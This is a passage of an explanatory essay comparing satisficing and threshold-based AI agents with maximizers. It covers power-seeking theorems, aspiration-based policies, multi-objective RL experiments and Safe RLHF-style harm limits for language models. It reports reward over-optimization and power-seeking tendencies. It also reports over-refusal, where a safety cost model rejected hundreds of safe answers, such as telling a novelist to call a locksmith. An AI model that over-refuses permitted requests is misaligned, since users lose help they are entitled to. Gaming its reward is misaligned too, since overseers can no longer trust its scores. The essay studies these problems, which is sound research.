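Other replies changed what the satisficer wants. A gamble can meet a requirement on the expected number of paperclips even if it almost always fails. A 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips gives an expected 10, which is enough for an agent that needs 9. One of Armstrong's readers suggested capping the score in each outcome at 9 and then averaging. The gamble then scores almost nothing, and nine certain paperclips get the highest possible score. Sally would have no reason to change either, because the tenth paperclip would add nothing and her expected score would be 8.5 in both cases.

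An agent with a capped score is still a maximizer, as Armstrong noted. If its score is capped at nine paperclips, it doesn't want more, but it may obsessively count the ones it has to make sure there are nine.

Another proposal was to set an upper limit as well as a lower one. If the agent wants the expected number of paperclips to be between 8 and 11, it has a reason not to turn into a maximizer, because that could push the number far above 11. Armstrong replied that this is just a maximizer with a bounded utility function and that the disagreement was only about wording. His reply is right about the cap, but it fails for the range because an even chance of 0 or 20 paperclips averages 10, which is within the range, while a certain 0 or a certain 20 is outside it. As with the coin flip, no score for individual outcomes can produce this pattern.

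Upper limits restrict only the quantities they cover. An agent with a limit on paperclips but none on electricity could still use enormous amounts of power to check its paperclip count.

### Do satisficers seek power?

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli reached a more general conclusion about agents that don't maximize. They count how often different goals lead an agent to keep its options open. In their example, Pac-Man can go left and die, or go right and get either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign scores of 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings. Death scores highest in two of them, so a maximizer stays alive in the other four.

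The result holds for any "retargetable" decision rule, not only maximizing. Retargetable roughly means that whenever the rule favors death, swapping the scores of the endings makes it favor survival. The tendency is stronger if several distinct swaps do this. Turner extended the result to satisficers, which in his version pick at random among the outcomes that reach the required level. His thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), sets out the same approach for choices among lotteries.

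We can work through Pac-Man's case:

- If the required level is 10, only the best ending is acceptable, so the satisficer acts like the maximizer.
- If it is 5, two endings are acceptable. Death is one of them in four of the six cases, and Pac-Man then dies half the time. In the other two cases he always survives.
- If it is 0, everything is acceptable, and Pac-Man dies a third of the time in every case.

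Averaged over the six cases, the chance of dying is one-third at every level, so lowering the threshold does not change the chance of surviving.

This tendency comes from counting endings and doesn't require the agent to want power. An agent that ignored its scores and picked an ending at random would show it too. The result also gives every reassignment of the scores equal weight, so it doesn't show which goals real agents are likely to have. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad argues that such theorems don't establish what the case for existential risk from AI requires.

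For satisficers, the assumption that they choose at random among acceptable options matters most. Suppose the first ending means switching off instead of dying, and the agent always switches off if that is acceptable. It then switches off in four cases out of six at a required level of 5, and in every case at 0. This reverses the tendency to keep options open, and the theorem no longer applies because the rule isn't retargetable in the necessary way. So whether satisficers keep their options open depends on how they choose among acceptable options, not only on their thresholds.

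### Passing thresholds from one decision to the next

Sally's problem was that she needed a different threshold after winning the toss. Simon recognized that finding the best sequence of choices means choosing a strategy for the whole sequence at the start, which is usually too hard. As a compromise, he suggested giving each decision two payoffs, one for what the agent gets immediately and one for the position it is left in, such as its savings. But to set a threshold for its position, the agent has to know what it can still achieve from there.

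In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) calculate how an agent can meet its aspirations on average. The agent starts with an aspiration set, which contains the acceptable averages for the totals it will have accumulated by the end. It knows the probability of every consequence of its actions, it never returns to an earlier situation, and the process eventually ends. The set can have upper as well as lower limits, and it can tie several quantities together. For example, if an agent has to buy ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, for at most one euro each, its set includes every suitable combination of apples, oranges and cost, and it never needs to combine these into a single score.

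Suppose that Sally lowers her level to 8.8. The method then works like this:

1. **Work backward to find what is feasible.** After a loss, Sally gets 8. After a win, she can get any average between 9 and 10 by randomizing between accepting and refusing. Before the toss, she can therefore get any average between 8.5 and 9.
2. **Locate the acceptable averages.** They run from 8.8 to 9. Their midpoint, 8.9, lies 80% of the way from the lowest feasible average to the highest.
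3. **Find the matching point after the toss.** After a win, the point 80% of the way along is 9.8. After a loss, only 8 is possible. The average of the two is 8.9, as it should be.
4. **Carry the range over.** Centered on 9.8, a range of the same width runs from 9.7 to 9.9. After a loss, the range has to shrink to the single value 8.
5. **Choose an action.** After a win, Sally refuses the 9 paperclips with a probability between 70% and 90%, which keeps her average in the new range.

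Her average before the toss is then between 8.85 and 8.95, so she meets her original goal. If she had kept her level at 9, the acceptable range would have shrunk to 9 before the toss and 10 after a win. She would then have been certain to refuse the offer, without needing to rewrite herself.

Sally's range after a win also excludes 10, the most she could get, although her original range included the maximum. Dima and colleagues note that an agent can start as a satisficer and later avoid maximizing where a satisficer might still maximize.

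With two desires, the feasible averages form a polygon instead of a range. Each corner comes from a policy that doesn't randomize, and there can be a great many. To simplify the calculation, Dima and colleagues replace the polygon with a triangle whose corners come from three of these policies, chosen so that the triangle includes an acceptable point. For d desires, they need d + 1 policies. Every point in the triangle is a mixture of its corners, and mixing the corners of the next situation's triangle in the same proportions gives the matching point there. The agent moves its acceptable set to that point without changing the set's shape, and shrinks it if part of it falls outside the triangle.

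Choosing an action takes more care, because most actions pull the averages in some direction. The agent picks one candidate freely from all its actions. For each corner of the triangle, it also picks an action that can move the averages toward that corner. It then slides and shrinks its acceptable set to fit what each candidate can achieve. Finally, it assigns the candidates probabilities that bring the overall average back into the acceptable set, giving the free choice as much probability as possible. If the free choice leans toward friendship, for example, the agent gives some probability to an action that leans the other way.

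The researchers prove that suitable probabilities always exist and that, once the agent has its reference policies, the computation grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between situations. They couldn't prove how long it takes to find those policies, but in 1,000 simulations for each number of desires d from one to eight, it took fewer than 2d + 1 attempts on average.

The free choice lets the agent consider criteria other than its thresholds. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that resemble a trusted default, or that avoid situations where a malfunction could make the world very unpredictable. They advise against strictly optimizing these criteria and favor some randomness, since a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. Turner's result is a reason not to rely on randomness alone, because an agent that chooses at random tends to keep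 its options open.

The guarantee covers only averages. If the acceptable set requires at least 4 for each desire, the flip between (10, 0) and (0, 10) still passes. Dima and colleagues mention that the agent can try to reduce the spread of the totals, for example by preferring actions whose acceptable sets stay close to the current one.

The same method can handle outcome thresholds with a stated probability. The agent adds a quantity that equals 1 if both desires end up at 4 or more and 0 otherwise. The average of this quantity is the probability of success, so an average of at least 0.9 means at least a 90% chance that both desires are satisfied. The coin flip then fails, because its average is 0. But the agent has to keep track of how much friendship and income it has accumulated, because success depends on both final totals. Situations that differ only in those totals now count as separate,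 which can greatly increase the number the agent has to consider.

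## Do thresholds prevent extreme trade-offs?

Suppose the outcome of each option is certain and the agent measures every level correctly. If its thresholds are feasible, no desire with a threshold ends up below its minimum, however much the agent could gain by neglecting it. So a friendship threshold rules out the linear sum agent's choice of spending no time with friends. But it doesn't limit what the agent gives up to reach that minimum, and it doesn't protect desires that have no threshold.

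### The price of a minimum

Suppose only friendship has a threshold, set at 4, and the agent maximizes income among the options that meet it. When an hour with friends produces one unit of friendship, the agent chooses (4, 6.6).

If an hour with friends produces only 0.5 units of friendship, the constrained maximizer needs eight hours to reach 4 and chooses (4, 2.2). The linear sum agent chooses (0, 11), and the square-root agent chooses about (1.56, 7.56). At 0.4 units an hour, reaching 4 takes the whole day, so the constrained maximizer chooses (4, 0), while the square-root agent chooses about (1.07, 8.07). The threshold causes the extreme trade-off in this case, because the constrained maximizer gives up all its income to meet it.

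Whether (4, 0) is a mistake depends on why the person set the threshold at 4. If the desire were for food, and 4 were the least a person could survive on, it would make sense to give up all other income for it. But someone who chose 4 when a unit of friendship cost 1.1 units of income might not have chosen it at the new price of 2.75.

Adding a threshold for income doesn't solve the problem. If the agent also required 1 unit of income, it would reject (4, 0). No other split gives it 4 units of friendship, so no split would meet both thresholds. The agent would then have to lower a threshold or compare shortfalls, and its choice would depend on how it did so.

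*How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum* (2010) makes a similar argument about sufficientarianism, the ethical view that what matters is whether people have enough. Its thresholds apply to different people instead of different desires. According to the article, sufficientarians give no weight to small benefits for people above the threshold when the alternative is to relieve suffering below it. But rare diseases and hard-to-prevent accidents will always push some people below the threshold. A society that put these people first would have to spend everything it could spare on harder and harder cases, so the minimum would in effect become a maximum. The argument depends on how common such cases are, and the article claims only that the necessary conditions are likely.

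A firm can face the same problem. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) describes a mining company that has promised customers a set amount of its product. It could move most of its workers to exploratory digging, which might pay off hugely or leave it unable to deliver. Treating the contracts as an unbreakable constraint may be too strict, because the managers might be willing to break them for a large enough gain. Subtracting the contractual penalty from the profit may be too lenient, because it leaves out the damage to the company's reputation. The researchers suggest computing the best plan for each of several estimates of that damage and letting the managers choose among them.

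The 10-hour agent could do something similar. At 0.5 units an hour, it could compare (4, 2.2) with (3, 4.4) and (2, 6.6) before deciding whether to insist on 4. But to choose among them, it would need some idea of how much friendship is worth, which Simon's chooser lacks.

### The jump at the threshold

A threshold can lead to extreme trade-offs when the agent has to choose between two jobs instead of dividing its own time. Suppose one job gives it 3.99 units of friendship and 11 of income, and the other gives it 4 of friendship and 1 of income. An agent that maximizes income subject to a friendship threshold of 4 takes the second job, giving up 10 units of income for 0.01 units of friendship. If the choice is between (4, 6.6) and (8, 6.5), it takes (4, 6.6), giving up 4 units of friendship for 0.1 units of income, because it gives no weight to friendship above 4.

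An agent that maximizes the sum would accept (8, 6.5), because friendship above the threshold still adds to its score, but it would also take the job that pays 1.

The jump rarely matters when the agent can divide its time freely. If the agent gains one unit an hour, going from 3.99 to 4 takes 36 seconds and costs 0.011 units of income. At 0.4 units an hour, it still costs only 0.0275 units. The jump does the most harm when the options are far apart, as jobs and houses often are.

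Thresholds can also distort the choice when no option meets all of them. If each threshold is 4, an agent that counts how many it meets would rather raise one desire's score from 3.99 to 4 than another's from 0 to 3.99.

A threshold doesn't have to create a jump. *Sufficiency or Priority?* (2006) describes a weaker form of sufficientarianism that gives extra weight to benefits for people below the threshold. The extra weight shrinks to zero as they approach the threshold, so the last small step counts for little more than any other. An agent could treat its desires the same way, but it would need to decide how much extra weight to give at each level, which can't be worked out from the threshold alone.

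### Why some desires get only the minimum

When the constrained maximizer chooses (4, 6.6), it gives friendship exactly its minimum because any more time with friends would lower its score. If the threshold were 2, friendship would get 2. A threshold agent that requires at least 4 for each desire accepts anything from 4 to 6.36 hours with friends, and would average 5.18 if it chose uniformly at random. It might still pick 4, but it has no reason to prefer 4 to any other amount in that range.

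Maximizing doesn't always have this effect. The square-root agent with a friendship threshold of 4 still chooses 4.76, because that amount maximizes its score even without the threshold. A desire gets only its minimum when maximizing the score without a threshold would give it less.

People who work to someone else's targets often act like the constrained maximizer. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) examine the targets the British government set for England's public health service in the early 2000s. They explain that a target puts pressure on those who fall short but gives those who exceed it a reason to let their performance slip, so results tend to cluster around the target.

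One target required family doctors to see patients within 48 hours. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter complained to Prime Minister Tony Blair that, because of it, many local health bodies wouldn't book appointments more than 48 hours ahead. They could meet the target while making it harder for patients to plan a visit.

A manager may care about a target only because of the reward for meeting it, whereas the 10-hour agent wants friendship for its own sake. But if the agent maximizes income once it has enough friendship, this difference doesn't affect its choice.

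### Measurement errors and safety margins

An agent that aims for exactly 4 units of friendship has no room for error. Suppose an hour with friends produces 5% less friendship than the agent believes, so that four hours produce only 3.8 units. The agent then misses its threshold. With the same error, a threshold agent that chose uniformly at random between 4 and 6.36 hours would miss the friendship threshold only about 9% of the time.

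Errors can do much more damage in larger problems. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, solved 90 linear programs from a standard collection, then made random changes of up to 0.01% to the coefficients that were unlikely to be exact. In 13 of the programs, the original optimal solution then violated some constraints by more than 50% of the required value.

In one program, the worst possible change of this size violated a constraint by 450%. This can happen only if the constraint's terms are thousands of times larger than the required value and nearly cancel out. The friendship threshold is much less sensitive, because a 0.01% error in the hourly rate causes a shortfall of only 0.01%.

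The remedy is a safety margin. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski required the constraints to hold for every plausible value of the coefficients. Protecting the solutions against errors of 0.1% never worsened the objective by more than 1%.

The 10-hour agent can protect itself against a 5% error by spending 4.21 hours with friends instead of 4, which lowers its income from 6.6 to 6.37. The same protection lowers income more when friendship is harder to produce. If an hour produces only 0.5 units of friendship, income falls from 2.2 to 1.74. At 0.4 units an hour, the agent already spends the whole day with friends, so it has no time left for a margin.

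### Desires without a threshold

If only friendship has a threshold and an hour spent on it produces one unit, a threshold agent accepts 10 units of friendship and no income as readily as 4 units of friendship and 6.6 of income. An agent that maximizes income wouldn't choose the first option, but it would still neglect a desire missing from its list, as the first theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell implies.

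Jobst Heitzig, who co-authored the aspiration method with Dima and colleagues, has argued that an agent with a modest target would do less damage. Such an agent can stop once it has enough of what the score includes, so it has less reason to exploit what the score leaves out.

Heitzig used the example of a content website from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. The site has levels of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four levels can add up to at most 100. The system's objective counts only ad revenue and engagement quality. Suppose those two start at 3 and the other two start at 6. The squares then add up to 90, and the designers' total, which counts all four levels, is 18.

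- If the system maximizes revenue plus engagement, the other two fall to 0 and the designers' total drops to 14.1.
- If the system only has to bring revenue plus engagement to 7, it can raise each to 3.5 and leave the other two alone. The squares then add up to 96.5, and the total rises to 19.
- If the target is 14, revenue and engagement use up almost the whole limit. The other two can be at most 1 each on average, and the total is at most 16.

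In this case, the system can reach any target up to about 7.5 without taking anything from the omitted attributes.

A modest target makes it possible to spare diversity and well-being, but doesn't guarantee it. A system that raised revenue and engagement to 3.5 each and let diversity and well-being fall to 0 would also meet the target of 7, and the designers' total would be only 7. Heitzig's argument therefore holds only if the agent has some reason to leave other things alone.

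Heitzig's research project tries to supply such reasons. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* suggests general safety criteria, such as how much the agent changes its environment, how novel its behavior is and how drastically it could alter the world. An agent that preferred small changes would probably leave diversity and well-being at 6. The project's working hypothesis is that useful criteria of this kind exist, but it had reached no clear conclusions when the introduction appeared.

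The argument also fails if the agent keeps maximizing after it reaches its target. Suppose the website must keep ad revenue at 3 or more and otherwise maximizes engagement. It keeps revenue at 3, raises engagement to 9.54 and lets the other two fall to 0. The designers' total is 12.5, which is even lower than when it maximized revenue plus engagement without a threshold.

Maximizing an incomplete score can increase or decrease total value, depending on the starting point. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth considers a world whose value is the sum of happiness and beauty. If both start at 2, maximizing happiness alone raises the total from 4 to about 4.25, because beauty can't fall below 0. If both start at 3, the same choice lowers the total from 6 to about 4.25.

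Neth shows that maximizing such a score eventually makes things worse than they are now if some omitted feature is currently above its minimum and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. The website meets this condition because the designers' total could be at most 17.3 if diversity fell to 0, compared with 18 at the start.

Neth considers "chill optimization", in which people let a system maximize an incomplete score and stop it when things start to get worse. This works only if somebody notices the decline in time, which Neth warns is difficult when the effects are delayed or hard to measure. A modest target doesn't depend on anyone noticing a decline, but someone has to guess in advance how much is safe to ask for. Neth also points out that several scores can still miss features that nobody can measure, and the same is true of thresholds.

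A modest target sometimes does worse than maximizing. In *VojtaKovarik's Shortform*, VojtaKovarik objects to the assumption, shared by Neth and by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, that raising one attribute means lowering another once resources are fully used. In the example, two neighbors spend a month plotting to burn down each other's houses and then do it. Both would be better off, and would save effort, if they did nothing.

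VojtaKovarik says such opportunities are common because people are far from using their resources perfectly. An agent that maximized income would exercise if that helped it earn more, but one content with 4 units of income might not.

### Diminishing returns, maximin and soft penalties

An agent can avoid some extreme trade-offs without a strict minimum. The square-root agent does so through diminishing returns. A maximin agent picks the option whose lowest level is highest. A soft penalty lets the agent fall short of a threshold but lowers its score when it does.

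Suppose the soft-penalty agent scores each option by its income minus the square of friendship's shortfall below 4. A shortfall of 0.1 then lowers its score as much as losing 0.01 units of income, and a shortfall of 2 as much as losing 4 units. The table shows what each agent chooses as friendship becomes harder to produce. The last column shows how much income would persuade each agent, starting from (4, 6.6), to give up all its friendship.

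| Rule | 0.5 units an hour | 0.4 units an hour | 0.05 units an hour | Income for which it gives up all friendship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear sum | (0, 11) | (0, 11) | (0, 11) | Above 10.6 |
| Sum of square roots | (1.56, 7.56) | (1.07, 8.07) | (0.02, 10.52) | Above 20.9 |
| Soft penalty | (2.9, 4.62) | (2.63, 3.78) | (0, 11) | Above 22.6 |
| Maximin | (3.44, 3.44) | (2.93, 2.93) | (0.48, 0.48) | No amount |
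| Income with a friendship threshold of 4 | (4, 2.2) | (4, 0) | No option passes | No amount |

The maximin agent and the constrained maximizer never give up all their friendship for income, but they also give up the most income for friendship when it is scarce. At 0.05 units of friendship an hour, the maximin agent gives up more than 95% of the income it could have earned, as does an agent that minimizes its largest shortfall. Some conflict is unavoidable, because an agent can't always protect a minimum level of one good and also limit how much of another it gives up.

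The jump at the threshold is easier to avoid. Every agent in the table except the constrained maximizer chooses the job with (3.99, 11), which pays more, over the job with (4, 1).

Diminishing returns help only when desires compete. Vamplew and colleagues point out that an agent with a single objective will still maximize it even if each further unit adds less to the score. They suggest making such an agent stop by using a score that falls once the agent has received more than a satisfactory amount.

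All three alternatives need information that a threshold doesn't. When an hour with friends produces 0.5 units, doubling the penalty would move the soft-penalty agent's choice from (2.9, 4.62) to (3.45, 3.41), so the agent has to know how bad a shortfall is. The maximin agent needs a common scale for friendship and income. When an hour with friends produces one unit, recording income in units four times as large would move its choice from (5.24, 5.24) to (2.16, 8.63), measured in the old units. An agent that maximizes income subject to a friendship threshold would make the same choice in either unit.

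Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, favor a smooth score in which gains have diminishing returns and the penalty for losses grows exponentially. They think several objectives can't be handled without some common scale, and that finding the right one is an unsolved problem. They also warn that an agent with many objectives and severe penalties might never act at all, though they suggest this could be a good time for it to ask a person what to do.

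## What happened when learning systems were given thresholds?

*Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) compared smooth scores with thresholds in small simulated worlds. Other researchers have since given thresholds to language models. Most of these thresholds apply only to averages, and few of the studies compared them with well-tuned weights.

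### Bottles, boxes and doors

The simulated worlds come from *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, a 2021 article by Vamplew, Foale and two colleagues. In each world, a program learns by trial and error and receives two rewards, one for doing its job (performance) and one for avoiding damage (alignment).

- In the bottle tasks, the agent carries bottles along a corridor until it has delivered two. It can hold two at once, but it then has a 10% chance of dropping one on a tile. Dropped bottles break in one version, and in the other the agent can pick them up again. Leaving a bottle behind costs 50 points.
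- In the box task, the agent has to push a box out of its way. Pushing it into a corner is quick but irreversible, while pushing it from the side takes more steps and leaves the agent able to undo the move. Each wall that the box ends up touching costs 25 points.
- In the door task, the agent can reach its goal in 10 moves by walking around, in 6 by going through doors and leaving them open, or in 8 by closing them behind it. Leaving a door open costs 10 points.

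The best agent from Vamplew and his co-authors ranks actions lexicographically. It first compares them by min(alignment, k), where k is the threshold, and uses performance only to break ties. If any actions reach the threshold, it acts as a constrained maximizer and picks the one among them with the best performance. If none does, it picks the one with the highest alignment. The values it compares are estimates of the expected total reward after each action, so k is an expectation threshold.

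Smith and colleagues wanted a compromise between adding the levels and looking only at the lowest one. They call this "soft maximin", because it favors whichever objective is doing worst without ignoring the other. Their agents transform each level x and then add the results. They tried four transformations:

- SFELLA uses ln(x + 1) if x is positive and 1 − e⁻ˣ otherwise.
- ELA uses 1 − e⁻ˣ everywhere.
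- LELA uses x + 1 − e⁻ˣ everywhere.
- SEBA uses x for performance and −x² for alignment, which can't exceed 0.

These sums can be almost as strict as a threshold. Under SFELLA, a performance level of 4.6 offsets an alignment level of −1, but offsetting −3 requires a performance level of about 190 million. ELA's transformed levels never exceed 1, so no performance level can offset an alignment level below about −0.69.

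To find out how much the units mattered, the researchers ran each task nine times: once with the original rewards, and eight times with either performance or alignment multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100. After 5,000 rounds of practice, the agent using the best smooth score and the lexicographic agent did almost equally well. The interesting differences were in how many mistakes the agents made while learning. The table gives average scores during practice, with SFELLA's first and the lexicographic agent's second.

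| Task | Original rewards | Performance × 100 | Alignment × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 5.57, 2.55 | 5.38, 2.04 | −4.33, −0.21 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.44, 26.40 | 27.11, 27.41 | 16.39, 17.02 |
| Box | 11.06, 10.91 | 10.86, 9.90 | 2.97, 10.67 |
| Doors | 4.31, 4.51 | 4.94, 4.01 | 2.98, 2.06 |

SFELLA beat the lexicographic agent in 23 of the 36 versions, often narrowly. Its clearest advantage was with breakable bottles, where it won seven of nine versions. With the original rewards in that task, the lexicographic agent scored 2.55, well ahead of LELA's 0.56 and SEBA's 0.94, which contradicts the paper's claim that the lexicographic agent did worst at every scale.

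Smith and colleagues suggest that SFELLA learned quickly with breakable bottles because an exponential score reacts strongly to the large penalties there. With a smooth score, the agent can also see whether it is getting better or worse at every level, not just at the threshold. But strong reactions can also lower scores. When the researchers multiplied performance by 100, ELA's score fell to −16.27 with breakable bottles and −27.93 with doors.

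Rescaling performance shouldn't change a fully informed lexicographic agent's preferences, since the agent uses performance only to break ties. Rescaling alignment can change them, because the threshold k stays fixed while the penalties grow or shrink. In the box task, all five agents scored about −15 when alignment was scaled to a hundredth of its original value. The lexicographic agent may have failed because the smaller penalty no longer breached the threshold.

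The researchers scored every agent with a weighted sum in which one unit of alignment counted as much as 10 to 50 units of performance. They didn't include an agent that maximized this same sum. The experiment therefore compares a threshold with curved scores, but doesn't show how either would do against well-tuned weights.

### Why thresholds are hard to learn

The lexicographic agent could balance the two objectives, but it sometimes stopped doing anything useful while learning. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) notes that earlier methods of this type were heuristics without guarantees and that some failed to reach the goal.

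Thresholds are a problem for the usual learning methods, which rely on the Bellman equation to calculate an action's value from the values of the situations it leads to. This works if the best next step doesn't depend on what the agent has already collected, but with a threshold it does. If the 10-hour agent needs 4 units of friendship and otherwise wants income, it should spend its next hour with friends when it has 3 units so far, and working when it has 4. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) presents lexicographic algorithms that provably converge to the best policy, and uses them to impose safety constraints.

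Heitzig's research project ran into a similar difficulty with agents that aim for a particular average reward. Its experiments used versions of Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent estimates the value of each action from experience, whereas Dima and colleagues assume the probabilities are known.

The simplest way to track a target is to subtract each new reward from it. Suppose an agent's target is an average total of 10 points, and its first action earns either 15 or 1 with equal probability. If it earns 1, it needs 9 more and can get them. If it earns 15, it needs −5 more, which is impossible if it can't lose points. Its average total is therefore (15 + 10)/2 = 12.5.

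Sally's method in the paperclip game avoids this error by carrying over the target's relative position, but simple subtraction gave more stable results in the experiments. The agents did reasonably well at repeated choices among slot machines but struggled in more complex worlds.

Part of the reason is that hitting a target takes more accurate estimates than maximizing does. A maximizer's estimates can be far off as long as they are in the right order, but an agent that carries over the target's position needs accurate values. In one variant, the estimates were still too low after 100,000 training steps, and Sally's method only caught up with subtraction after a million. Even then, the agents did poorly at crossing an empty grid. Each agent had a single reward and a target for its average, so these experiments didn't test trade-offs between desires or compare thresholds with weights.

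### Safe RLHF and limits on reward scores

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a separate reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. The developers then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

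Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and others introduced in 2023, separates helpfulness from harm. A reward model scores how helpful a response is, and a cost model scores how harmful it is. Training maximizes the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a limit d. It does this by maximizing

average reward − λ(average cost − d)

and adjusting the multiplier λ along the way, as primal-dual methods do.

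Safe RLHF still does well against newer methods. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a version of Llama with 3 billion parameters. It struck the best balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, according to both specialized scoring models and the general-purpose model GPT-4o-mini. The other methods included using a weighted score to choose among an unchanged model's responses. Because Safe RLHF retrained the model, that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold.

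A limit on cost works only as well as the cost model scores answers. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) had a Safe RLHF model answer 1,000 prompts. Safe RLHF's cost model passed 94 of the answers, and human experts judged 86 of those safe. From the same 1,000 answers, the researchers' own cost model passed 714 that the experts judged safe. Safe RLHF's cost model must therefore have rejected at least 628 safe answers.

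Pandit and colleagues blame this partly on sensitivity to keywords. For example, a novelist who asked how a character could realistically pick a lock was told to call a locksmith. Safe RLHF's cost model classed that response as unsafe.

Another proposed cause is the training data. When people compare two harmless responses, they have to mark one as more harmful, which can push its score into the unsafe range. Labels marking each response as safe or unsafe should correct the error, but comparisons outnumber them. For example, five responses have five labels and ten possible comparisons.

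Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) used limits for a different purpose, to keep training from pushing a reward model's score too high. A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, and responses can get worse when its score rises past a certain point. The researchers ran experiments to find where this seemed to start, then trained the language model to stay below that score. Their limit is a modest target of the kind Heitzig recommends.

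Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested this method using a reward model with 8 billion parameters in place of a human judge. They trained three smaller reward models, with between 774 million and 2.7 billion parameters, to imitate the large one, and then trained the language model Alpaca-7B on the smaller models' scores. The limits kept those scores near the threshold, but the large model's score kept changing.

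Quality can change while the score stays the same, as it could with the content website's target. Dai and colleagues got the best results from their own method, which steers the language model away from responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. They also tried several weights on the penalty for straying from the original model, but compared these with their own method, not with the limits.

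### SITAlign's threshold for harmlessness

SITAlign, the method in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, intervenes each time the language model picks its next token (a word or part of a word), without retraining the model.

The researchers first checked whether a threshold for harmlessness made sense. They had Zephyr-7B-β, a small open language model, answer prompts from a safety dataset, and a reward model scored the answers for harmlessness from −36 to 0. They divided this range into six equal parts and asked GPT-4 to judge answers from each. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the answers scoring at least −12 to be harmless, though it judged a few to be harmful. The researchers concluded that a score of −12 was enough.

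At each step, SITAlign takes 10 candidate tokens and estimates how helpful and how harmless the finished answer would be after each one. It weights these estimates using a multiplier calculated with a quick approximation, then makes the tokens with the best totals more likely. The threshold applies to the average over possible next tokens. With a threshold of −12, an even chance of an answer scoring −4 or −20 therefore passes, even though −20 is far below the threshold.

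The main comparison was with MOD, a method that maximizes a weighted combination of the two scores. GPT-4 rated both methods' answers from 1 to 10 and compared them with a baseline model's. SITAlign's rate of matching or beating the baseline on helpfulness was 22.3% better than MOD's. In another test, with MPT-7B-Chat and a threshold for humor, its advantage in helpfulness was about 10%.

MOD, however, did better on harmlessness. SITAlign's threshold was low enough that its answers matched or beat the baseline on harmlessness only half the time. The two methods traded off helpfulness and harmlessness differently, and MOD might have given more helpful answers with a smaller weight on harmlessness. The paper doesn't report the weights it used, so the 22.3% is weak evidence that thresholds beat well-tuned weights.

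The researchers also varied SITAlign's threshold. Raising it made the answers less helpful, while the gains in harmlessness leveled off. This supports the idea that some level of harmlessness is enough, though maximizing a combined score with diminishing returns for harmlessness would fit the same pattern.

### A threshold that holds only on average

Pandit and colleagues also object to how Safe RLHF enforces its limit. They argue that Lagrangian training guarantees the limit only on average. The average could be over the rounds of training or over the responses of one finished model.

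Meeting a limit on average over training is little use to a developer who releases only the last version, which may be at one extreme of a swing like the linear 10-hour agent's. A finished model can also meet a limit on average harm across its responses while giving a few very harmful responses among many harmless ones.

Pandit and colleagues' remedy, from October 2025, is a fixed penalty. Their model maximizes

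average reward − λ × max(average cost − d, 0),

where λ stays the same throughout. A model within the limit pays nothing, and unlike in Safe RLHF, lowering the cost further earns no credit.

A large λ keeps any violation small. Let R be the largest possible difference between two models' average rewards. A model that meets the limit has no penalty, and a model that exceeds it can get at most R more reward. The second model can score at least as well as the first only if its penalty, λ times the excess, is no larger than R. The best model therefore exceeds the limit by at most R/λ.

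Pandit and colleagues prove a bound of this kind, but in practice they chose a moderate λ by trying several values, which brings back the tuning that a threshold was supposed to avoid. Their limit also applies only to the average cost over responses. Enforcing it on every response would be strict in the same way as Simon's Rule E, but they explain that this would mean training against the worst possible response, which they expect to be brittle.

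People compared the new model with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. Counting ties as half, they preferred the new model in 59% of comparisons for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness. The paper's abstract gives about 60% for both. On 120 "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving harmful answers, the new model gave 106 safe responses and Safe RLHF gave 22. The cost model that scored those responses had also been used to train the new model.

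The researchers replaced the cost model and the penalty at the same time, and trained the new cost model partly on jailbreak responses, so the improvement may have come more from measuring harm better than from the fixed penalty. The human comparisons included two other safety methods but no plain weighted sum.

### Steadier training

Li, Ju and Shroff (February 2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, address the problem of guarantees that hold only for the average over training. Their method adjusts the model and the multiplier according to where each seems to be heading. For example, if the average shortfall has dropped from 5 to 3, the method updates the multiplier as if the shortfall were already 2 × 3 − 5 = 1. This damps the swings that occur when the multiplier keeps reacting to old shortfalls.

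The researchers prove that the last version converges to the best policy if training can produce any mix of responses. For an actual neural network, they prove that it gets close, within a margin that depends on errors in the updates.

The simplest example has two possible responses. One has a reward of 1 and a safety level of −0.7, and the other has a reward of 0 and a safety level of 0.3. The average safety level must be at least 0, so the model may give the unsafe response up to 30% of the time. Ordinary updates keep overshooting this share, while the new updates settle on it. The final model meets the threshold exactly on average, but 30% of its responses fall below it.

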